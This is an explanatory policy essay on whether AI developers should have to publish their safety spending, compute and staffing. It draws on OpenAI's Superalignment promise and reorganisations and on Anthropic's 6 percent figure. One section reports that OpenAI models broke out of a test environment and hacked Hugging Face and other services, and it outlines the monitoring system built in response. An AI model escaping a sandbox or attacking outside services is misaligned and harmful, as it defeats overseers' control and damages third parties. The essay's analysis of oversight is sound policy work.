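# Would Mandatory Public Disclosure of AI Companies' Safety Spending and Staffing Improve Safety?

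## What a disclosure rule would publish and how it could change behaviour

A safety-resource disclosure rule would require companies that build advanced AI to publish how much money, computing power and staff they devote to making it safe. Such a rule is a disclosure mandate, which is a legal duty to publish specified information but not to reach any particular level. A company that spent almost nothing on safety would comply as long as it published the figure. Supporters hope that employees, customers, lawmakers and others would react badly to a low figure, and that companies would spend more to avoid that reaction.

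The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union contain no such rule. A few companies have voluntarily promised or published figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports that safety work made up about 6 percent of the company's research compute, by the company's own classification. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, often measured in chip-hours. Outside AI, nursing homes, charities, health insurers and mines have had to publish comparable figures for years, and researchers have measured what followed.

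A disclosure rule would improve safety only if it led companies to give more resources to safety and those extra resources made AI safer. Companies could respond by spending more without making AI much safer.

### What AI companies must publish now

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. "Frontier" models are the most powerful ones. Kodama and Chen (2026) set out the law's terms in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. The law covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have stricter duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, work with third parties and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained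 model. The promises in the framework are binding, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking one. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires a more detailed safety framework, but Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring third-party evaluation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and noted that legislators had dropped that requirement from both the California and New York bills before the final versions. The American Enterprise Institute's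 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as central to all of them.

The European Union's rules come closer to covering resources. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI offers developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means. The Act's safety requirements generally apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Measure 8.2 of the Code commits signatories to provide appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people who manage risk. An appendix calls for adequate compute, staff and engineering support for the teams that test models. Neither provision specifies amounts. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead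 uses the state of the art as its standard, and signatories accept that they will often have to match it, whatever that costs. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to request information. The Commission could therefore learn a company's safety budget without the public seeing it.

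None of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Code requires a company to publish its safety spending or how many staff it counts as working on safety.

Several bills in Congress would extend disclosure. One, from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. A House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers to disclose a resource figure, the computing power they use to train and run a model, according to Alston Privacy's summary. This total would not show how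 much of that power goes to safety.

Critics of the present laws think publication is too weak a tool. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and sets no minimum standard, so a developer could lawfully publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's own stated aim in *California SB 53* (2025) is also modest. It intends to increase transparency, and it notes that safety will depend in part on the care developers take. A spending rule would share both of the weaknesses ARI identifies unless it came with an auditor and a legal minimum for the reported figure. However, readers could compare a company's spending figure with last year's and with a rival's, which would make a small effort harder to hide than it is in a prose description.

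### What the figure would count

Lawmakers would first have to decide which companies must disclose. The simplest option would be to use the thresholds in SB 53 or the EU AI Act, which already cover the leading developers. Lawmakers would then have to choose whether companies report money, compute or headcount. All three are input measures, which count resources used, unlike outcome measures such as injuries or incidents. Each can also be reported as a safety share, meaning the amount devoted to safety divided by a stated total.

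The unit matters because different kinds of safety work use the three resources in different proportions. Training and testing large models takes a lot of compute, while writing a threat model or interviewing biologists about weapons risks takes hardly any. A rule that counted only chip-hours would miss most of that second kind of work. Headcount would include it but has a newer problem, because AI systems now do part of the research, and Anthropic measures how much. A company could halve its safety team, hand the work to AI agents and do more safety research than the year before, yet report a fall in headcount.

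The choice of what to include can matter even more than the unit. Suppose a developer spends $25 billion in total, including $10 billion on research. The research budget includes $400 million for alignment and testing research (getting models to do what their developers intend and checking whether they do), $300 million for filters that block misuse, $800 million for training models to behave well, and $500 million for security.

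| What counts as safety | Safety spending | Share of research budget | Share of all company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and testing research only | $400 million | 4% | 1.6% |
| Also misuse filters | $700 million | 7% | 2.8% |
| Also training models to behave well | $1.5 billion | 15% | 6% |
| Also security | $2 billion | 20% | 8% |

The highest figure is more than twelve times the lowest, even though the company does exactly the same things in all eight cases. A reasonable person could defend every row. Misuse filters prevent real harm, though a company would need some of them anyway to avoid being taken to court. Training a model to behave well makes it both less dangerous and a product people will pay for. Security prevents the theft of a powerful model and also protects trade secrets. The denominator is just as open to argument, particularly for a company like Google, whose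 spending includes many businesses besides AI. Dividing by all company spending would make Google look far less concerned with safety than a specialist developer with an identical research programme.

A single disputed item can make a large difference to the safety share a developer reports. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that new safety monitoring would add about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). If a developer bore that overhead on all of its research compute, monitoring would make up a sixth of the new total (20 parts in 120). Under a definition that included monitoring, the developer could report a safety share of nearly 17 percent even if it ran no safety experiments.

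This freedom makes gaming possible, meaning that a developer can improve a reported figure without improving what it is meant to show. The most common way to game a ratio is to reclassify existing work into a better-looking category. The developer in the table could go from 4 to 7 percent in a year by placing its filter team under the head of safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) met the same difficulty in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and chose to count work as capabilities when in doubt. A safety figure could likewise include only work that is clearly safety work. That would limit reclassification but leave out some spending that does reduce harm.

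An accounting rule can also discourage the activity it counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers the cost and compute of developing a model, which some laws use to decide which companies to regulate. Its seven principles aim to limit gaming without penalising responsible risk management. If safety testing adds to a total that triggers regulation, a company near the threshold has a reason to test less. If the company had to publish the share it spends on safety, it would want to count as much testing as it could. If lawmakers used one set of accounts for both purposes, companies would argue for a narrow definition of safety in one filing and a broad one in the other.

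Even with a fixed definition, the amount a company spends on safety and the share of its research budget that this represents can move in opposite directions. Suppose the developer in the table raises its alignment and testing research from $400 million to $500 million while its research budget grows to $15 billion. Its safety spending rises by a quarter, but the share falls from 4 percent to 3.3 percent. If a rule required only the share, the company would appear to be cutting back on safety, while the amount alone would hide how much faster the rest of its research had grown. A rule could require both figures and the total research budget at little extra cost.

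### Who might react to the figure

Of the ways disclosure could change companies' behaviour, recruitment has the most direct testimony behind it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and his account concerns practices, not budgets. But the mechanism is plausible because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and published figures would let a candidate with two offers compare the companies' safety spending and staffing.

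Existing staff may pay even closer attention. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). People willing to sign such a letter would probably read their employer's safety figure, and they are better placed than any outsider to notice when it includes a team that does not work on safety.

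Customers have less reason to act. A hospital choosing an AI supplier wants to know whether the product leaks data or gives wrong answers, and it can learn little about either from the share of research spending that goes to alignment. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who never bought the product. Large public buyers may be an exception, since a government department could require a minimum share in its contracts.

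Investors could press companies to spend more on safety or less. Some would see low safety spending as a warning of lawsuits or bans, and others would see high safety spending as money that a competitor is putting into a better model. Companies would also compare themselves with their rivals. One that spends half the industry average might raise its budget, while one that spends double the average might cut its budget because it could still look respectable. If both did so, spending would move towards the middle of the range, and the industry's total would rise only if the increases were larger than the cuts.

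Journalists would rank companies by the figures, and lawmakers could cite them. In a letter that Senator Britt's office published, the four sponsors of the Senate bill compare public reports on AI models to nutrition labels and argue that disclosures about security and user safety help outside evaluators, governments and consumers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, explain SB 53 as using disclosure to gather evidence for a better decision later, because policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. On this view, publishing spending figures could be useful even if no company changed its spending in the first year. The figures would show legislators what companies now spend and what minimum they could reasonably demand, and companies that expected such a minimum might raise their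 spending in advance.

Disclosure could also change how a company behaves without anyone outside it reading the figures. A company whose safety staff are spread across a dozen teams may never have counted them. It would have to do so to publish a figure, and an executive who had believed that 10 percent of staff worked on safety might find that the share is 4 percent.

### Why disclosure might work, and why it often fails

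Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave the standard account of how these reactions lead to results in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies in fields such as corporate finance, food and pollution. They describe a chain in which every step depends on the one before:

1. The company publishes the required information.
2. The people who could use the information notice it, understand it and take it into account.
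3. They choose differently, for instance by picking another supplier or employer.
4. The company notices the change and connects it with the disclosure.
5. The company responds by improving the thing that lawmakers cared about, and not merely the figure.

The chain is fragile. If steps two to five each had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about one time in four. Fung, Graham and Weil found that disclosure policies work best when the information becomes part of decisions people already make, arrives when they are choosing, and can be used at a glance. Their favourite example was the letter grade that Los Angeles restaurants have had to post at the door since 1998. In an influential study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning.

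In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined that example with more complete data and found that the effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards, and it fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The chain may still describe how disclosure works when it works, but without a comparison group, a fall in harm after a mandate is poor evidence that the mandate worked.

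By contrast, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails and that better drafting will not fix it. Their examples are mostly forms that ordinary people are given when they borrow money, agree to surgery or install software. Most people do not read these forms, and many who do cannot follow them. Simplifying a form helps little because the decision itself is hard. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for people's limited attention. They argue that lawmakers keep passing such mandates because they cost the treasury almost nothing and provoke little opposition, and that a legislature that has passed one may feel it has dealt with the problem.

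How far this applies to AI safety spending depends on who has to read the figure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most persuasive about lay people facing an unfamiliar choice, and almost nobody expects the average chatbot user to study a developer's research accounts. For several of the routes above, it would be enough if a few hundred researchers, reporters and legislative staff read the figure, and reading such material is already part of their jobs. The point about lawmakers is harder to dismiss. In September 2026 ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that greater visibility into AI development would keep falling short without binding federal standards. If Congress adopted a spending figure as a compromise in place of such standards, the public could be worse off even if every company reported honestly.

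Expert readers do not remove the danger at the fifth step either. They may recognise a reclassified figure, but only if the company publishes the categories behind it and someone checks them. This is why *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that third-party auditors verify any report of how companies divide their compute.

### How much would be enough

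A reader who learns that a developer's safety share is 6 percent needs a benchmark to judge whether that is high or low. The best-known one comes from "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (*Science*, 2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Even on the most generous count, the developer in the table would fall about $1.3 billion short of the target. On the narrowest count, it would have to multiply its safety spending by more than eight. The call includes no accounting definition that would settle which count applies, but its inclusion of ethical use points to a broad one.

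In the more recent *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The 25 percent is the midpoint of a range, 20 to 30 percent, that ptd gives as the lower bound for safety's share of capital costs at nuclear plants. The 205 appears to rest on a comparison of disasters. ptd estimates the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the worst AI-enabled attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion, a gap of roughly seven or eight doublings, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. The strongest public model at the time of the attack scored 169, and adding seven or eight doublings gives 204 to 209.

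The post itself calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the nuclear comparison is also weak. Engineers understand well what containment buildings and backup cooling do in a finished plant, while much of AI safety spending goes on finding out what would work. The post also attracted very little support on the forum. The post's more useful idea is to tie the required share to capability, so that the requirement rises as a company's models become more dangerous.

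Other proposals limit capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, with 51 percent going to serve customers. Such a cap restrains the work that creates the danger, however the company uses the freed compute. But a fast-growing company can meet a 25 percent safety target and still do more capabilities research every year.

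## OpenAI's compute promise and its reorganised safety teams

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. No law required the company to report whether it had done so.

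### What OpenAI promised

The words "to date" limit the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left those words out of its 2023 report, so its readers could easily have expected a fifth of all OpenAI's compute until 2027. OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

OpenAI also did not publish a schedule. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent figure (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

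These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's 2023 chips could supply 100 units of compute a year and its total supply then doubled annually, it would have 1,500 units over the four years.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
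| A fifth of the 2023 level, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's supply at the 2023 level, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |

The wording of the promise rules out the interpretation in the top row but allows the other three. Under the two least generous of those, OpenAI could keep its promise with little more than 1 percent of its compute.

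It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence at the start of its announcement, suggesting that they belonged together. Further down, it assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main research bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models. On a fair reading, teams other than Superalignment could use the compute, but only for the problem of controlling superintelligent systems.

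### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn published his investigation on 21 May, a few days after Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely refused. The team published one notable paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute held back its more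 ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. All spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and people close to one team may not know what other teams were spending on the same problem. But they agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike's public account fits theirs. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

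Their accounts show that the team at the centre of the announcement could not get the compute it asked for, even though it asked for far less than OpenAI had advertised. They do not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as worded, since the most lenient reading gives OpenAI until July 2027 to use the compute.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer that summer, after five U.S. senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They asked whether the company would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage would be. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment, which NDTV (2024) reported as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Kwon described a narrower commitment, which covered the resources OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, over a multi-year period. He added that the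 company had always intended them for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

The announcement supports what Kwon said about the number of teams but not what he said about the purpose, because "AI safety" includes filters, misuse testing and much other work that OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate. He also did not say how much of the promised compute OpenAI had used so far. The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was abandoning the promise, so by reaffirming it the company avoided the only question that required a number.

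### Counting safety staff from an organisation chart

Safety headcounts can be misleading, as the Superalignment team shows. Leike said at the launch that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Anyone who counted the new team as new safety staff would have counted many of the same people twice. When OpenAI closed the team ten months later, its headcount fell from about 25 to zero, although some former members continued similar projects elsewhere in the company.

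Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, tried to count people by their work instead. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports him saying that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do), and that about 16 remained by August 2024. His figures measure a loss of staff rather than a change of team names, but they are one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and they omit people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

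OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since then. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks, to another research role, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. That October it disbanded its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, and other departments absorbed the work, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company closed that team early in 2026 and transferred all seven employees.

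OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily. Zeff, who first reported the change in Wired, quoted Chen as saying that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster and that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

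In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of what the company called streamlining before going public. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

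Two outlets that had repeated the Financial Times story handled the denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and reported that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's removal as head of preparedness. Constantin (2026) kept the original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added OpenAI's statement, and pointed out that nobody disputed the division of work by subject. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams, so OpenAI and the Financial Times may have been describing much the same arrangement and disagreeing about whether to call it a team.

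Under a headcount rule, such a disagreement would greatly change the reported figure. A company might have 1,000 research staff, with 100 in a safety department and another 300 who spend a fifth of their time testing models for dangerous abilities or training them to behave well. Its organisation chart would show 100 safety staff. If the company closed the department and moved its members into the groups that build models, the chart would show none. If it instead merged the department with a research division of 400 and called the result Research and Safety, it could report 500. In all three cases, the same people would be doing the same safety work, equivalent to 160 full-time posts.

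Counting hours by task would avoid these jumps, but someone would have to record the hours. Regulators can check nursing-home staffing against payroll data, whereas an AI company's payroll would not show how an engineer's time was split between alignment and product work.

Even an accurate headcount would miss part of what changes in a reorganisation. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, so the team lost far more than one post in 25 when he left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke among four senior people in safety, ethics and mission alignment who had recently left. If a company replaced all four with junior researchers, its reported headcount would stay the same.

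Merging safety teams into other teams can help or harm safety. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the possible benefits of moving Superalignment's researchers into the main research arm in 2024, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with the people training a model may spot problems sooner and have a better chance of getting them fixed. They may also find it harder to object when their manager is responsible for finishing the model. In the case of Preparedness, Constantin worried that no single team would see the whole picture any longer. A headcount does not show which effect is larger.

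### The 20 percent monitoring overhead

A 20 percent figure appeared again in August 2026, but it referred to something different. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded with tighter security and a new monitoring system, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

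The system starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

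OpenAI requires this monitoring when its stronger models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. For Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all tool use. It estimated that monitoring adds computing equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with wide variation between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, including its attempts during reinforcement learning. Constantin reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

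The denominator is therefore only the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. If a company used 1,000 units of compute and monitored 100 of them, monitoring would add 20 units, or about 2 percent of the new total. If it monitored 500 units, the share would be about 9 percent. OpenAI did not publish the proportion it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out from its estimate what share of its compute goes to safety, or compare the estimate with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research compute.

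The two OpenAI figures also cover different things. The 2023 promise was for research on an unsolved problem, and its size depended on chips the company already had. Monitoring catches bad behaviour in models that OpenAI is training or using now, and its cost rises with the amount of risky activity. If OpenAI doubled its tool-using training runs, it would spend about twice as much on monitoring them, and could truthfully report a large increase in safety spending because it was doing more of the work that made monitoring necessary. If engineers found a way to run the same checks with half the compute, reported safety spending would fall while protection stayed the same.

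If safety is defined broadly enough, monitoring alone could fulfil the 2023 promise. In the last year of the table above, the company has 800 units of compute, and the least generous readings of the promise require it to devote a total of 20 units to safety. It could use all 20 to monitor 100 units of inference, without running any alignment experiments. This would arguably fit Kwon's phrase "AI safety", but not the 2023 announcement.

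Some of the most burdensome safety measures would hardly show up as spending. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The main burden of a pause is delay, which does not appear in a count of chip-hours used for safety. A pause would raise safety's share of compute, though, if the company did less capabilities research and so used less compute in total.

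### What a mandate since 2023 would have revealed

If a law in force from January 2023 had required AI companies to publish their annual safety spending and headcount three months after each year ended, OpenAI's first report would have appeared at the end of March 2024, about seven weeks before Leike resigned. If the law had required quarterly reports after 45 days, the public would have seen figures for July to September 2023 by mid-November, half a year before Kahn's article. People would not have had to risk their shares in the company to reveal the information.

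An early report would have exposed Superalignment's shortage of compute only if the law had required a separate figure, in chip-hours, for research on controlling future systems. If the law had required only total safety spending on the company's own definition, OpenAI could have included its work on ChatGPT's safety and reported a respectable number while Superalignment lacked compute. To check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, readers would also have needed to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023, which the company would probably have considered a trade secret. An auditor could have checked the percentage without publishing the total.

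Figures for the compute used would still not have shown that requests were refused, perhaps the most revealing detail in Kahn's account. A team may use little compute because it was denied more or because it didn't need more. Lawmakers could require companies to publish requests as well as allocations, but teams would then have a reason to request more compute than they could use.

Annual headcounts would have lagged well behind the press. Newspapers reported the end of Superalignment within days, while a report on 2024 would have appeared in March 2025. The reorganisation of July 2026 would not appear in an annual report until March 2027. Depending on the definition of safety staff, the report on 2024 might have shown the loss of a whole team or no change. A count based on the work people did would have been more useful, because it could have confirmed or corrected Kokotajlo's estimate that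 almost half the specialists had gone.

It is harder to say whether publishing figures earlier would have got the team more compute. Its members already knew about the shortage, and their complaints had not fixed it. When the story became public, OpenAI faced criticism, received a letter from senators and reaffirmed its promise, but it had already disbanded the team. Publicity in November 2023 would at least have come while Leike was still at OpenAI and could use it.

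The duty to report might also have changed the promise. If OpenAI had known in July 2023 that it would have to publish its progress, it would have had a strong reason to define the 20 percent precisely, but also a reason to promise less or nothing.

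## Anthropic's published share of research compute spent on safety

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. It also released measurements of the share of its AI research that AI systems now carry out and of how well it can oversee AI agents, which are programs that work through long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic had not promised a share of compute in advance, as OpenAI did. OpenAI has not published how much of its promised compute researchers received.

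No law required Anthropic to publish this. A few days earlier Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down together, and Anthropic said the public needed more information to judge such a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's wish to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Anthropic counted compute in particular because AI research depends on it, so how a company divides it shows where its effort is going. Anthropic also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", which matters because companies that agreed to slow down would need some way to check on each other.

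### What the 6 percent includes

The 6 percent is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, not of all its compute. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic did not count work that makes models both safer and more capable, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are smaller models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic therefore described 6 percent as a conservative estimate.

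These exclusions could greatly affect the reported share. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of research compute, 60 of them purely for safety. If another 100 units go to work that is partly about safety, counting them would raise the safety share from 6 to 16 percent. If classifiers use 40 more units outside the research total, adding those to both the safety compute and the total would raise the share to about 19 percent. Anthropic did not publish the amounts it excluded, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a broader definition would put its share at 7 percent or 20 percent.

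Still, leaving out the mixed work makes the estimate more believable. A company that wanted to impress its readers would have counted that work, and few people could have objected. Anthropic's published figure looks small beside the benchmarks its critics use. It is less than a fifth of the one-third share that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for, and about a quarter of the 25 percent in the LessWrong proposal, although neither proposal used Anthropic's definition.

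Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly measure the company's effort on safety. A safety headcount would help readers judge that effort, but Anthropic did not give one with its estimate.

A headcount might have become outdated quickly anyway. By August, Claude was leading 26 percent of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and people had some involvement in all of it. If safety research is changing at a similar pace, a February count of safety staff would have been a poor guide to the amount of safety research by the end of summer.

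Another number in the release has already caused confusion. IT之家 reported that safety took about 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven research, twice its share of research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that AI-driven research took up about 12 percent of all research compute. Only the first figure is about safety, and it would mean that Anthropic's AI agents devote an unusually large part of their compute to it. At least one professional journalist seems to have misread a short, voluntary release. A disclosure law could prevent this with fairly little effort by requiring a table of amounts, with each percentage next to the total it came from.

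### One week in July

A single week is a small sample of research that changes from month to month. The largest jobs in AI development are training runs, which occupy many chips for a limited time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other work. But a run that uses a tenth of the year's compute can use far more than a tenth of the compute during the weeks it runs.

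Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week, including 400 for one large training run and 60 for safety. The safety share is 6 percent. If the run ends and the company uses those 400 units to serve customers the following week, research compute falls to 600 units and the safety share rises to 10 percent, although the safety researchers' work hasn't changed. A company that could choose which week to report could choose one without a large training run.

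There is no sign that Anthropic picked a flattering week, and a company doing so would presumably have found one with a higher number. IT之家 reported that Anthropic called its measurements prototypes and hoped to keep publishing such data. One week is reasonable for a first attempt. A disclosure mandate would need a longer period, probably a full year, with quarterly figures shown separately so readers could see how much the share varies.

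The estimate will become more useful if Anthropic repeats it. If the same method gave 4 percent a year later, even readers who disagreed with the definition would learn that other research had grown faster than safety research. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

### Who could check the figure

Anthropic's claim that compute is easy to verify is stronger for total compute than for the share used for safety. Chips are physical objects that use electricity, and rented chips appear on a supplier's bill. An auditor with access to a company's job records could determine fairly well how much compute it used in July. To determine how much went to safety, the auditor would also need to know what each job was for, and some jobs fit more than one category.

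In September, readers had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it had sorted the jobs. The company said it planned to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators' duties would include monitoring the measurements in the release. IT之家 noted that comparing companies would also require a common method and independent verification.

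Anthropic has since let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend several months investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its report in November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the findings from the perspective of a METR employee who did not work on the project. The report does not confirm the 6 percent, because METR did not study the safety share. But it does show that a company can give outside investigators deep access to its research without making everything public, since METR kept some material out of the public version. Evaluators could check a safety share in the same way, by examining the jobs and publishing only the result.

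Anthropic offers this access voluntarily, however, and a company with a worse figure could decline to. Voluntary disclosure tends to come from companies that expect to look good, or at least honest. A mandate could help mainly by producing figures from companies that would not otherwise disclose them.

### How journalists and rivals responded

Anthropic published its method and encouraged other developers to release comparable figures. None of its main rivals appears to have released any by early December 2026. Before Anthropic's release, OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute being monitored, but that is not a measure of the share of research compute spent on safety.

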